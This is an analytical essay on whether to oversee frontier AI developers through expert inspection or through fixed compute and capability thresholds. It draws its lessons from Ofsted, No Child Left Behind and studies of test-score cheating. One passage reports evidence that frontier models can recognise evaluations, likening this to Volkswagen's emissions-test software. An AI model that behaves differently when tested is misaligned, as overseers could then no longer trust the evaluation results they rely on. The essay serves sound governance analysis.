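# Expert inspection or fixed thresholds for overseeing frontier AI developers

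## Two ways to decide when a regulator steps in

A frontier AI developer trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Anyone who oversees such a company has to decide when to demand its records, order stronger safeguards or delay a release. Regulators in many fields make this kind of decision in one of two ways. In expert inspection, trained people gather varied evidence about an organisation and judge it as a whole. With a fixed threshold, a legislature or regulator sets a number in advance, and crossing it triggers a duty or an intervention, regardless of how experts might judge the organisation overall.

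Governments have run schools under both designs for decades. In England, inspectors from Ofsted, the national inspectorate, visit schools and grade them. In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 attached sanctions to test results. In *The Three Faces of Education Accountability*, the American education analyst Chester Finn classes the American law as "results-driven" accountability and inspection as "professional" accountability, in which experienced practitioners judge other practitioners. Finn has long favoured the results-driven kind, but concedes that it is far better at finding troubled schools than at fixing them. He thinks the professional kind produces excellent plans for improvement but has almost no means of enforcing them.

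Regulators can use a number to determine who is covered, when to inspect, or what happens next. Under Title I, the main American programme of aid for disadvantaged pupils, a school may spend the money on all its pupils if at least 40 per cent of them come from low-income families, as the Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)* explains. English law sets the timing of inspections by requiring Ofsted to return to a school within five school years. Under No Child Left Behind, test scores determined what happened next. A crude rule can do more harm when it triggers sanctions than when it determines coverage, because an organisation wrongly sanctioned may lose its leaders, while one wrongly covered may have some extra forms to fill in.

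### How an Ofsted inspection runs

England has had school inspectors since 1839. For most of that time they advised ministers and schools, and they did not publish their reports on individual schools until 1983. John Major's government created Ofsted in 1992 to inspect every state school on a regular cycle and publish every report. Freedman (2023), in *How could Ofsted and the Department for Education reform school inspections*, describes the purpose of inspection as shifting from advice to accountability, backed by the risk of sanctions.

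A school can now expect a full inspection about once every four years. According to Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), the lead inspector usually phones between 9.30 and 10 on a Monday morning, and the team can arrive the next day. In a longer call later that Monday, lasting up to 90 minutes, the head teacher describes the school's circumstances and places it on a five-point scale. By 8am on the first day of the inspection, the school must hand over documents including minutes of governors' meetings, attendance figures, records of suspensions and the names of pupils it has taken off its roll.

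The visit lasts two days. Under Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026), the team visits lessons with the school's leaders, looks at pupils' work, talks to children at break and lunch, and meets a group of staff it picks at random. Inspectors also select about six or more pupils, mostly children with disabilities, in poverty or known to social services, and look closely at how each one does in class and what support they get. When checking child safety, inspectors are to look beyond what the school chooses to show them.

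The team grades each area of the school's work separately, using a method Ofsted calls "secure fit". A school that meets all the expected standards in an area gets "expected standard". If it also meets all the strong standards, it moves up a grade, and there is an "exceptional" grade above that. A school that falls short gets "needs attention" or, if inspectors find one of a list of grave failings, "urgent improvement". Inspectors use judgement to decide whether a standard is met, such as whether leaders are doing enough for disabled pupils, but the grade then follows mostly by rule.

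The worst results put a school in a "category of concern". It "requires significant improvement" if it performs much worse than one could reasonably expect, and needs "special measures" if it fails to give an acceptable education and its leaders show no capacity to fix this. Before either label becomes final, other experienced inspectors review the evidence the first team collected, and they can ask for more. The school normally receives a draft report card (the format Ofsted brought in from November 2025) within 18 working days of the visit and has five working days to comment. It usually receives the final version within 30 working days, and Ofsted publishes it five working days later.

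Ofsted's part ends there, because it inspects schools but does not regulate them, and the government decides on the consequences. The Department for Education's *Support and intervention in schools* (2026) gives that decision to regional officials acting for the education secretary. By default, they transfer a school in special measures to an academy trust, a charity that runs state schools under an agreement with central government, though since September 2026 the law has allowed this rather than required it. A school that requires significant improvement normally gets a programme of support first. If Ofsted returns after 18 months and finds that the school still has not improved enough, a change of control becomes the default. The officials also consider attendance, staffing and exam results, though exam results have not been a trigger in their own right since 2019. The process still includes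 a formula, under which roughly two weak inspections in a row make a school "stuck", and that alone gives officials the power to intervene.

### How No Child Left Behind worked

The American law put the formula first. It required every state to test reading and mathematics each year in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and at least once more in the later years of high school, according to the Congressional Research Service's *K-12 Education*. Each state chose its own tests and decided what score counted as "proficient", but Congress set how fast the share of proficient pupils had to grow.

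The United States Code's *State plans* (2011) sets out the arithmetic. Each state used its 2001–02 results to calculate two percentages: the share of proficient pupils in its lowest-achieving group, and the share in the school one fifth of the way up the state's ranking, counting by enrolment. The state's first target had to be at least the higher of the two. The target then had to rise in equal steps to 100 per cent by 2013–14. A state that started at 40 per cent, for example, could climb in five steps of 12 points. Every school in the state faced the same target, however far below it the school began.

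Poor pupils, disabled pupils, pupils still learning English and each major racial and ethnic group had to reach the target separately, whatever the school's average, and at least 95 per cent of each group had to sit the tests. If one group fell short in one subject, the whole school missed "adequate yearly progress". The one exception, known as "safe harbor", let a group below the target pass if its share of pupils who were not proficient fell by a tenth in a year, say from 50 to 45 per cent, and the group also made progress on another measure such as graduation.

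Schools that took Title I money then faced increasingly severe sanctions under the United States Code's *Academic assessment and local educational agency and school improvement* (2010).

| Years of missed targets | What the school district had to do |
|---|---|
| Two in a row | Put the school in "improvement" status, approve a two-year plan and let pupils transfer to another public school |
| A third | Offer extra tuition as well |
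| A fourth | Take "corrective action", such as replacing staff, changing the curriculum or reducing the school's control over its own management |
| A fifth | Plan a restructuring for the next school year: reopen as a charter school, replace most staff, bring in an outside operator, hand the school to the state or make some other major change |

One good year or a natural disaster could delay the next stage of intervention. Districts had some choice of remedy at the later stages, but little say over whether a school faced intervention at all. A principal could argue that the data were wrong, for statistical or other substantive reasons, and the district had to rule within 30 days. States could add measures of their own, such as attendance, but these could only add schools to the list, not remove them.

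### The counterparts in AI

A compute threshold is based on the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number before training starts from the number of chips and how long they will run, so a regulator can apply the threshold before there is a model to test. But compute is an input to training and only an indirect sign of how dangerous a model is, so it is better suited to deciding which developers are covered than to deciding what a regulator should do about them.

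Capability thresholds are tied more directly to harm, because each is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer must have stronger safeguards in place. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting of experts from government and industry, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published frameworks containing thresholds. It adds that developers often set them for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for models acting autonomously. Developers check for these abilities with structured tests called evaluations, some of which involve human participants. The results are rarely as easy to interpret as a percentage of proficient pupils, because somebody has to judge whether they show that the model has the ability in question. By contrast, American aviation regulators limit the chance of a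 failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Some experts at the meeting doubted that anyone could yet set such a figure for AI, which is new, changes constantly, has many uses and offers few past accidents to count. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

The closest equivalent to a school inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with close to an employee's access. Tests of a finished model can show what it can do. Someone inside the company may also find out how managers reacted to an alarming result, or whether a launch date cut the testing short. Ofsted's teams leave after two days, so an evaluator who stays for months should learn more, but will also have more time to grow fond of the people they assess. Ofsted's inspectors also have a statutory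 right of entry, whereas an evaluator who comes by invitation sees what the company has agreed to show.

### How either design can go wrong

Reliability is how closely two assessors, or two assessments, of the same thing agree. People worry that inspectors are unreliable, and numerical measures can be unreliable too. In a group of ten pupils, one child's bad morning can lower the proficiency rate by ten points, so a school could pass one year and fail the next with no change in the teaching. Congress anticipated this, so it let states average up to three years of results and exempted groups too small to give reliable figures.

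An assessment's validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. Even a perfectly reliable assessment can have low validity. England's Progress 8 score compares pupils' results at 16 with their attainment at the end of primary school. University technical colleges generally admit pupils at 14, so much of the progress the score measures took place at other schools. These colleges also exist to prepare pupils for careers, which the score does not measure. Ofsted has its inspectors look instead at where pupils go when they leave.

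Gaming means improving a measured result without improving what it is meant to measure, or even while harming it. One form in schools is "off-rolling", in which leaders remove a pupil for the school's benefit rather than the pupil's. If the pupil was likely to do badly in the exams, the school's average rises although no pupil has learned more. The American rule that 95 per cent of each group must sit the tests was partly meant to prevent a milder version, in which staff encourage weak pupils to stay at home on test day.

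An overseer can also be wrong in two directions. One is to miss a problem by passing a failing organisation as sound. A school where 78 of 100 pupils are proficient meets a target of 70, even if only two of its ten disabled pupils are proficient. No Child Left Behind counted each group separately to catch such cases, provided the group was large enough.

The reverse error is a false alarm, in which the overseer treats a sound organisation as failing. The Act's targets produced more possible false alarms as they rose. Education Week (2011) reported that 38 per cent of American schools had missed them in 2010 and that federal officials were warning of 82 per cent the following year, though the head of the Center on Education Policy thought that very unlikely. In Iowa, 66 per cent of 1,288 public schools missed their targets in 2013–14, according to the Associated Press. Tri States Public Radio's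 *More Iowa schools need assistance* explained that the target reached 100 per cent for every group that year. The state's education director complained that the standards did not properly account for progress, though state officials have their own reasons to dislike a list of failing schools. Some of the schools on it were surely in trouble, but a label that covers two thirds of schools does little to identify them.

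Lowering the threshold would have reduced false alarms but let more failing schools through. Setting it requires deciding which mistake is worse, and a precise figure can hide that choice. In 2007–08 about 35 per cent of American public schools missed their targets, but the Congressional Research Service found that the share ranged from 7 per cent in one state to 80 per cent in another. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between schools. Some of it must come from the states' freedom to choose their own tests and pass marks, so the states had already exercised a good deal of judgement before they assessed any school.

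Schools are a useful comparison for AI because both designs were used there for a long time, on a large scale and with high stakes. Ofsted has inspected schools since 1993, and head teachers can lose their jobs over what it finds. The American targets applied to every public school in any state that took the federal money. Yearly tests of millions of children also gave researchers good enough records to check whether schools improved, cheated or merely looked better. But frontier AI differs from schooling in important ways. There are only a few developers, their products change within months, and some of the harms people fear from them could be irreversible. The comparison is probably more useful for understanding how organisations behave under each kind of scrutiny than for working out how to measure the danger in a model. The question is which design, or which mixture of the two, finds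 more of the organisations in real trouble with fewer false alarms and less gaming, and whether the answer also holds for frontier AI developers.

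## What theory predicts about judgement and fixed triggers

Most of the theory about acting on a fixed number is older than No Child Left Behind, and much of it comes from central banking, pay schemes and law. It gives good reasons to expect gaming, but also reasons to doubt that expert judgement is a simple solution.

### Measures that become targets

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

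Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an account of how the phrase spread, he describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed the figures anyway, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. Some of that may have been chance, since a measure picked for its excellent record will often do less well afterwards. But people also had a reason to change their behaviour. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, financial firms can invent another that serves the same purpose but isn't counted.

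The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart adds that the authority that set the target also wants to show that it has met that target, and may ignore manipulation it notices.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from social programmes in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). He argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the work it is meant to measure. Some American police forces came under pressure over the share of crimes they solved. They could raise it by recording complaints only after solving the case, which corrupted the statistics. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he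 had probably not committed, which undermined justice as well. In a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he thought some numbers held up well. He trusted Chicago's census more than its vote count, even though officials guarded the vote count far more carefully. His reason was that votes decided who got jobs and money, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On this view, a measure can look reliable for years and then deteriorate once something important depends on it. A clean record from a period of low stakes is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will resist gaming later.

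*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a 2006 study of targets in England's health service, in which Bevan and Hood used three categories of gaming drawn from the history of Soviet factories. In a "ratchet effect", managers hold back because they expect a good year to bring a harder target. In a "threshold effect", results cluster around the target. In an "output distortion", an organisation meets the target by neglecting something important that nobody measures. When the government set a target for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90 per cent of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been.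 Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because patients can misremember how long they waited.

The "safe harbor" rule in No Child Left Behind also created a ratchet, because a group of pupils qualified by cutting its non-proficient share by a tenth from the previous year's level. A group that cut its share from 50 to 40 per cent had to reach 36 per cent to qualify the next year, while one that cut it only to 45 per cent had to reach 40.5 per cent.

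### Effort moves to the measured task

Output distortion does not require anyone to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that it can follow from ordinary choices about how to spend time. One of their examples is a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test captures. Their formula for the best reward per unit of measured performance comes down to this:

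reward = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. The term k is the effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit spent on basic skills. R grows with the noise in the test and with the teacher's dislike of risk. In an invented example, the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher is indifferent to risk, so R is zero. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is one half, the best reward is 6 rather than the full 10. If B₂ is 20 instead, the best reward is zero. The test is as accurate as before, but any reward for doing well on it would now lose more value in thinking than it adds in basic skills.

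Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's care and attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without that care. The owner then does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. A builder on a fixed fee is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the owner asks, but a builder offered even a small bonus for punctuality will put all their effort into speed.

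The proof assumes that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and that every hour spent on one task makes an hour on the other harder. If work on one task instead makes the other easier, k is negative and rewarding the measured task improves both. For example, a school where reading practice also teaches children to reason should worry less about a reading test. Giving the tasks to different people can also help, because someone who does only measurable work has no other work to neglect.

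The bonus for each unit of output in these models influences everyone, whereas a fixed threshold mainly influences organisations close to it. A school far above its target can ignore the test, and so can a developer whose models are nowhere near a dangerous ability. The distortion should be worst among organisations that could just about pass, which may be the ones a regulator most needs to assess accurately.

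### What judgement depends on

Companies often supplement poor performance measures with someone's judgement. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) begins with firms that relied too heavily on numbers. Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profit on repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs. By contrast, investment banks can easily measure what each banker earns for them, but they also spend heavily on assessing the quality of the deals and how well the banker trains junior staff.

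In their model, a firm and a worker can both see what the worker has contributed, but neither could prove it to a court. They also have a measure that a court would accept, but it tracks the contribution imperfectly. On some days good work does not move the measure, and on others a little effort inflates it. If the firm bases pay on this measure alone, the best bonus, as a share of the contribution's value, is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance in how strongly effort moves the measure. With a perfect measure, v is 0 and the bonus equals the full value of the contribution. The bonus falls to half of that value when v is 1 and a quarter when v is 3. The firm keeps incentives weak because strong ones would often push the worker in the wrong direction.

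Paying on judgement avoids that distortion, but the firm can claim that a good worker did badly and keep the bonus. It will keep its promise only if the future profit from being trusted is worth more than the bonus. If the number is nearly accurate, the firm can break its promise and pay on the number instead. Workers expect this, so paying on judgement no longer works. If the number is too poor to sustain the business alone, improving it makes the relationship more valuable. The firm then has more to lose by breaking its promise, so it can base more of the pay on judgement.

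The parallel with regulation is loose, since a regulator does not keep a bonus for itself. Still, a developer that shows inspectors an embarrassing internal memo relies on a similar promise that they will judge it fairly and not punish the company for its candour. A court could enforce that promise only in part. The model implies that the promise is more believable when the regulator would lose a lot if companies stopped talking to it. The model is less useful on bias, because Baker and colleagues leave biased supervisors as a possible extension. Bias is one of the main worries about inspection, so tests of how often real inspectors agree are a better guide.

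### The case for fixed rules

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide this before anyone acts if they write a rule, such as a speed limit, but leave it to a judge or official to decide afterwards if they write a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, both for people who want to obey them and for officials who judge what happened.

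Rules therefore save work when the same question comes up often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten to apply. Both take 1,100 hours in total for 100 cases, and the rule takes less time beyond that. The United States has tens of thousands of public schools and only a few frontier AI developers, so this argument favours rules much more strongly for schools than for AI developers. But it compares only the work of writing and applying rules and standards, and rules have other advantages that do not depend on the number of cases.

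One advantage of fixed thresholds is predictability. A developer that expects to cross a compute threshold can budget for the duties that follow. Under a duty to take reasonable care, it may learn what "reasonable" means only after it has spent the money. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so a clear rule can also improve conduct.

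Rules can also be fast, because nobody has to assemble a team or settle an argument about leadership before a duty takes effect. Their speed depends on the data, though. Under No Child Left Behind, the first sanction came only after two years of missed targets.

A rule also applies in the same way to companies the minister likes and dislikes, and outsiders with the data can check that it did. Inspectors may judge a confident, well-connected organisation more kindly without noticing. Their discretion also gives a company a reason to lobby in every case. It can claim that a safeguard would be ruinously expensive, and the regulator may have no independent way of knowing. Such claims don't change how a fixed threshold applies, so companies will put their effort into the drafting instead, as American states did when they chose their own pass marks, but that contest happens once and in public.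 For a regulator facing a few very rich companies, resistance to case-by-case pressure may be the best reason to want a fixed trigger.

### Announcing the test or hiding it

If people teach to the test, an obvious response is not to tell them what is on it. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this to hiding police on a road. Suppose there are ten stretches of road and one police car, speeding is worth £20 to a driver on each stretch, and the fine is £100. If the car's position is secret, the expected fine is £10 a stretch and everyone speeds on all ten. If the police announce the position, drivers slow down on that one stretch, so announcing works better than secrecy. But if the fine is £300, the expected fine under secrecy is £30 a stretch, and drivers slow down on all ten.

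These figures are invented, but the reasoning comes from Lazear (2004), *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*. Keeping police locations secret works when police are plentiful or fines are high relative to the gain from speeding. Otherwise it is better to announce the locations, so that drivers have a strong reason to obey the limit there. For a similar reason, teaching to the test can help pupils who find learning hard. They may give up if the exam could cover anything, so they learn more when the teacher tells them what it contains, even if they study only that part. More advanced pupils should get a vaguer description.

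A regulator can also choose something between a permanent announced check and a thin secret one. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of unusually heavy surveillance. Similarly, a small regulator might investigate one developer in depth at an unpredictable time.

Frontier developers resemble the advanced pupils because they have skilled staff and plenty of money, which favours hidden tests backed by serious penalties. If penalties are small and checks are rare, an announced minimum may achieve more. Hiding the questions may also not be enough, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites evidence that frontier models can do this, and compares the risk to Volkswagen's software, which recognised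 an emissions test and changed the car's performance while it lasted. Models can adapt directly to a test if developers train on it or on its results, but not if it is kept out of training, so the essay goes too far when it argues that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. Even with a test kept out of training, a developer could still pick whichever version of a model happened to score best.

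### How much gaming would make inspection better

An invented example shows how these arguments trade off. A regulator oversees 1,000 organisations, of which 100 are unsafe. Inspectors catch 70 per cent of the unsafe organisations and wrongly flag 15 per cent of the safe ones, so they catch 70 and raise 135 false alarms. A metric that nobody games catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent, so it catches 90 and raises 45 false alarms. The metric is better on both measures, and two thirds of the organisations it flags are unsafe, compared with about a third of those the inspectors flag.

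Now suppose that a share g of the unsafe organisations the metric would have caught avoid detection by gaming it. The metric then catches 90(1 − g). Inspection catches 70, so it catches more than the metric once g exceeds 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

That comparison ignores false alarms. Let each missed unsafe organisation cost M and each false alarm cost F. Inspectors miss 30 organisations and raise 135 false alarms, so inspection costs 30M + 135F. The metric misses 10 + 90g and raises 45, so it costs (10 + 90g)M + 45F. Inspection is cheaper when

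30M + 135F < (10 + 90g)M + 45F

which simplifies to g > 2/9 + F/M. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, gaming has to exceed about 32 per cent before inspection is the better choice. If a miss is 100 times as costly, the figure is about 23 per cent. The table gives total costs in units of F.

| Method | Unsafe organisations caught | Cost if M = 10F | Cost if M = 100F |
|---|---|---|---|
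| Inspection | 70 | 435 | 3,135 |
| Metric, no gaming | 90 | 145 | 1,045 |
| Metric, 30% gaming | 63 | 415 | 3,745 |
| Metric, 50% gaming | 45 | 595 | 5,545 |

At 30 per cent gaming, the metric catches fewer unsafe organisations than inspection but still performs slightly better overall when M is 10F. When M is 100F, it performs clearly worse. People who fear irreversible harm from AI and people who fear needless delay could therefore agree on every fact about gaming and still choose different designs.

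The result also depends on how common unsafe organisations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, inspectors would raise about 148 false alarms and catch seven unsafe organisations. Inspection would then do better than the metric only if g exceeded 2/9 + 11F/M. At M = 10F that is more than 100 per cent, so the metric would do better even if every unsafe organisation gamed it.

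The model leaves out several things. Organisations can influence inspectors by charming them, hiding evidence or offering them jobs. If inspectors overlook a fifth of the unsafe organisations they would otherwise have caught, they catch 56, and gaming must exceed about 38 per cent before inspection catches more than the metric does. Regulators can also revise a metric once they see how people game it. Issues in Science and Technology recommends using several measures at once and having each evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone confirms that it still works. Revision would lower g for a while, although frequent changes would make the rules less predictable. If Campbell was right, g probably also rises with the penalty, so a regulator cannot increase the penalty and assume that gaming will stay the same.

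Errors do not average out across a handful of organisations either. Suppose one of five developers is unsafe and the error rates are as before. The inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of missing the unsafe developer. If their errors are independent, they also have a 48 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the other four, compared with 19 per cent for the metric. With only one unsafe developer, g becomes the probability that a single company will game the metric. A regulator could watch five companies for years without seeing enough failures to estimate g, so it would need evidence from a field with many more organisations, such as schools.

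## Traces of gaming in school test records

Researchers can measure gaming in schools because there are many schools and their pupils are tested often. They have found that staff game tests in four ways: falsifying results, choosing which pupils' scores count, concentrating on pupils near the pass mark, and narrowing their teaching to what the test rewards. Falsified results leave the clearest traces, so the best evidence about remedies concerns them.

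### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Before 1996, Chicago's schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. Then a new chief executive began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. From 1997, pupils in certain grades also needed a minimum score to move up a year. After the exam, school staff erased stray pencil marks on the answer sheets and darkened faint ones, which gave them the chance to change answers.

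In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched for teachers and administrators who had cheated on standardized tests. They had every test answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000. Counting each year separately, the data covered more than 700,000 pupils in over 40,000 classes.

They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and sank the next. They ranked each class's average gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, then followed the same pupils into the next year and calculated:

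fluctuation = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks in the middle both times gets a figure of 0.5. If an excellent teacher lifts a class to a rank of 0.95 and the pupils then make ordinary progress, the figure is about 1.15. If the class's rank instead falls from 0.95 to 0.1, the figure is about 1.71. A fall that large suggests that someone altered the answer sheets, because pupils keep much of what a good teacher taught them.

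Jacob and Levitt also used four measures of the answers themselves. The first found the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to have arisen by chance. The second measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, and the third measured whether the matching was much stronger on some questions than others. The fourth compared pupils with others who had the same total score, to see whether they had missed easy questions and got hard ones right. Fifteen weak pupils who all gave the same correct answers to the last five questions, usually the hardest, would stand out, but ten bright pupils who all answered the first five correctly would not.

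Strange answers and sharp swings in scores can each have an innocent cause. In most classes the two were only weakly related, but sharp swings suddenly became much more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship to estimate how many sharp swings to expect in this group without cheating, and treated the excess as cheating. Depending on where they drew the line for "strange", they estimated that staff cheated in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes each year on at least one of four tests. They summarise this as 4 to 5 per cent and regard it as a minimum.

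To test their method, Jacob and Levitt altered six answers for half the pupils in a class. The method caught the change less than 60 per cent of the time. When they altered three answers for a quarter of the pupils, it caught 4 per cent. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class only 2 per cent of the time. The method was unlikely to catch teachers who gave pupils extra time, and Jacob and Levitt deliberately left out teachers who filled in blanks at the end of the test, although this seemed to be common.

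The most convincing evidence came in spring 2002, when the city let them retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale.

| Type of class | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and unusually large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
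| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The average gain across the city on the first test was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths. The most suspicious classes therefore fell back to roughly average progress, while those with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of their gains. In the classes in the middle row, cheating had apparently hidden poor teaching, which is what a regulator would most want to know about. The city fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.

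Cheating also increased in response to pressure. In classes one standard deviation below average, one of the two new policies raised the cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1 per cent on any one test. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Chicago did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat of it was enough to increase cheating. This fits Campbell's argument about high stakes and suggests that the damage is worst among the organisations most at risk of failing.

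Jacob and Levitt think secure procedures, like those for American college entrance tests, could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. Comparisons between classes are consistent with that view, though they are not experiments. Cheating was about 50 per cent more common where teachers gave the exam to their own pupils. It was 65 per cent less common in classes that mixed two grades, where a cheating teacher would have had to deal with two sets of correct answers.

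### Marking up in New York

In New York, pupils take the Regents Examinations to graduate from high school, and for years their own schools marked the papers. The scores alone were reason to suspect a problem, because scores on a large exam should form a fairly smooth curve, with about as many pupils on 64 as on 65. According to Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's school of education, pupils were five times as likely to get 65, the lowest pass, as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

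Dee, Dobbie and colleagues compared actual scores with the smooth curve they would expect from honest marking. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of scores near the cut-offs. That is far higher than the Chicago figure, but the two measure different things. Jacob and Levitt estimated the share of all classes in which somebody cheated seriously, whereas Dee and colleagues looked only at scores where a mark or two would change the result.

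The motive may also have differed, since teachers who marked up scores may have been thinking more of the child than of the school's reputation. *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*, a summary of the research, cites the view that marking up was a "cultural norm" among the city's high schools, one that often spared pupils a retake or a lesser diploma. The record is just as unreliable either way, and a regulator who looks only for selfish motives would miss this kind of manipulation.

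Dee and colleagues found that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10. A false pass may greatly help a pupil who is close to dropping out, while another pupil may move on without relearning the basics and then be unprepared for harder courses.

The bunching disappeared after New York centralised marking. Because the reforms ended the manipulation, Dee and colleagues could use them to estimate its effects on pupils. Centralised marking is the clearest success among the remedies. The state only had to take marking away from people who cared about the result, without lowering the stakes or finding the culprits. No such separation exists when an AI developer grades its own safety tests.

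Researchers can use bunching, an excess of scores at or just above a threshold, to estimate how many scores someone raised to reach it. They can't tell which scores were raised, because many pupils with a threshold score of 65 earned it. The method also works only when scores are raised to reach a threshold. If a school adds five marks to every paper, the whole distribution shifts and no spike appears.

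### England's phonics check

England ran something close to a trial of a different remedy, in which teachers kept marking but no longer knew the pass mark. Since 2012, six-year-olds in state schools have taken a phonics check, which tests whether they can turn letters into sounds. According to Tes, each child reads 40 words aloud to a teacher, half of them invented, such as "kigh". The teacher decides on the spot whether each answer is right. Children who don't reach the pass mark take the check again a year later.

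The pass mark for the phonics check was 32 in the first two years, and the government told schools this in advance. This was to let them arrange extra help immediately for children who fell short, according to *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1 (2013)*, the official results for the second year. But schools also had their own reason to care about the results, because Ofsted's inspectors received them and had explicit instructions to consider them as evidence of how well each school taught early reading (Reedy, 2014, *Teaching or testing*). An inspector who relied on gamed results could therefore misjudge the school's teaching.

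In the first year, 580,127 children took the check and 58 per cent passed. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop (deevybee, 2012) plotted how many children had received each mark. The graph dipped just below the pass mark of 32 and spiked at 32. The Department for Education later reported that 7 per cent of children had scored exactly 32, while just under 2 per cent had scored 31.

Readers of Bishop's blog offered innocent explanations for the spike. One suggested that schools had given weak readers extra help until they reached the standard and then stopped. Bishop replied that such help would raise low scores without producing a jump at the cut-off. Others wondered whether the choice of words had caused the spike, but Bishop could not see how that would create a peak at exactly the pass mark. A 2011 pilot also counts against these explanations, because it had no pass mark set beforehand and showed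 no spike. The comparison is imperfect because the pilot used 18 versions of the check and gave schools less time with the materials.

Teachers could have produced this pattern without deliberately forging results. It can be hard to tell whether a shy six-year-old has pronounced "kigh" correctly, and a teacher who knows that the child needs one more mark may judge the answer more generously. The department wrote that teachers may have given the benefit of the doubt "consciously or unconsciously". Training and warnings about dishonesty would do little to prevent unconscious generosity.

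The department estimated in two ways how many children would have passed without the spike. It first removed the marks from 26 to 35 and drew a smooth curve through the gap, which gave a pass rate of 54 per cent. It then used the results of children well away from the pass mark to learn how background and earlier attainment predicted success, and applied this to the borderline children, which gave 46 per cent. The department considered the second method more robust, but that method counted every borderline child whose predicted chance of passing was below 50 per cent as a fail, which could easily exaggerate the correction.

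These estimates give a rough value for g, the share of failures that escape detection through gaming in the model of inspection and metrics above. If the true pass rate was 54 per cent, then 46 per cent of children should have failed and 4 per cent passed wrongly, so g was about 9 per cent. If the true rate was 46 per cent, then 54 per cent should have failed and 12 per cent passed wrongly, so g was about 22 per cent. With that model's invented error rates, inspection starts to catch more failures than the metric when g is almost exactly 22 per cent. The comparison is only illustrative, because the data describe children rather than organisations, but it shows that gaming can plausibly be large enough to matter and that experts with all the data may still disagree about its size.

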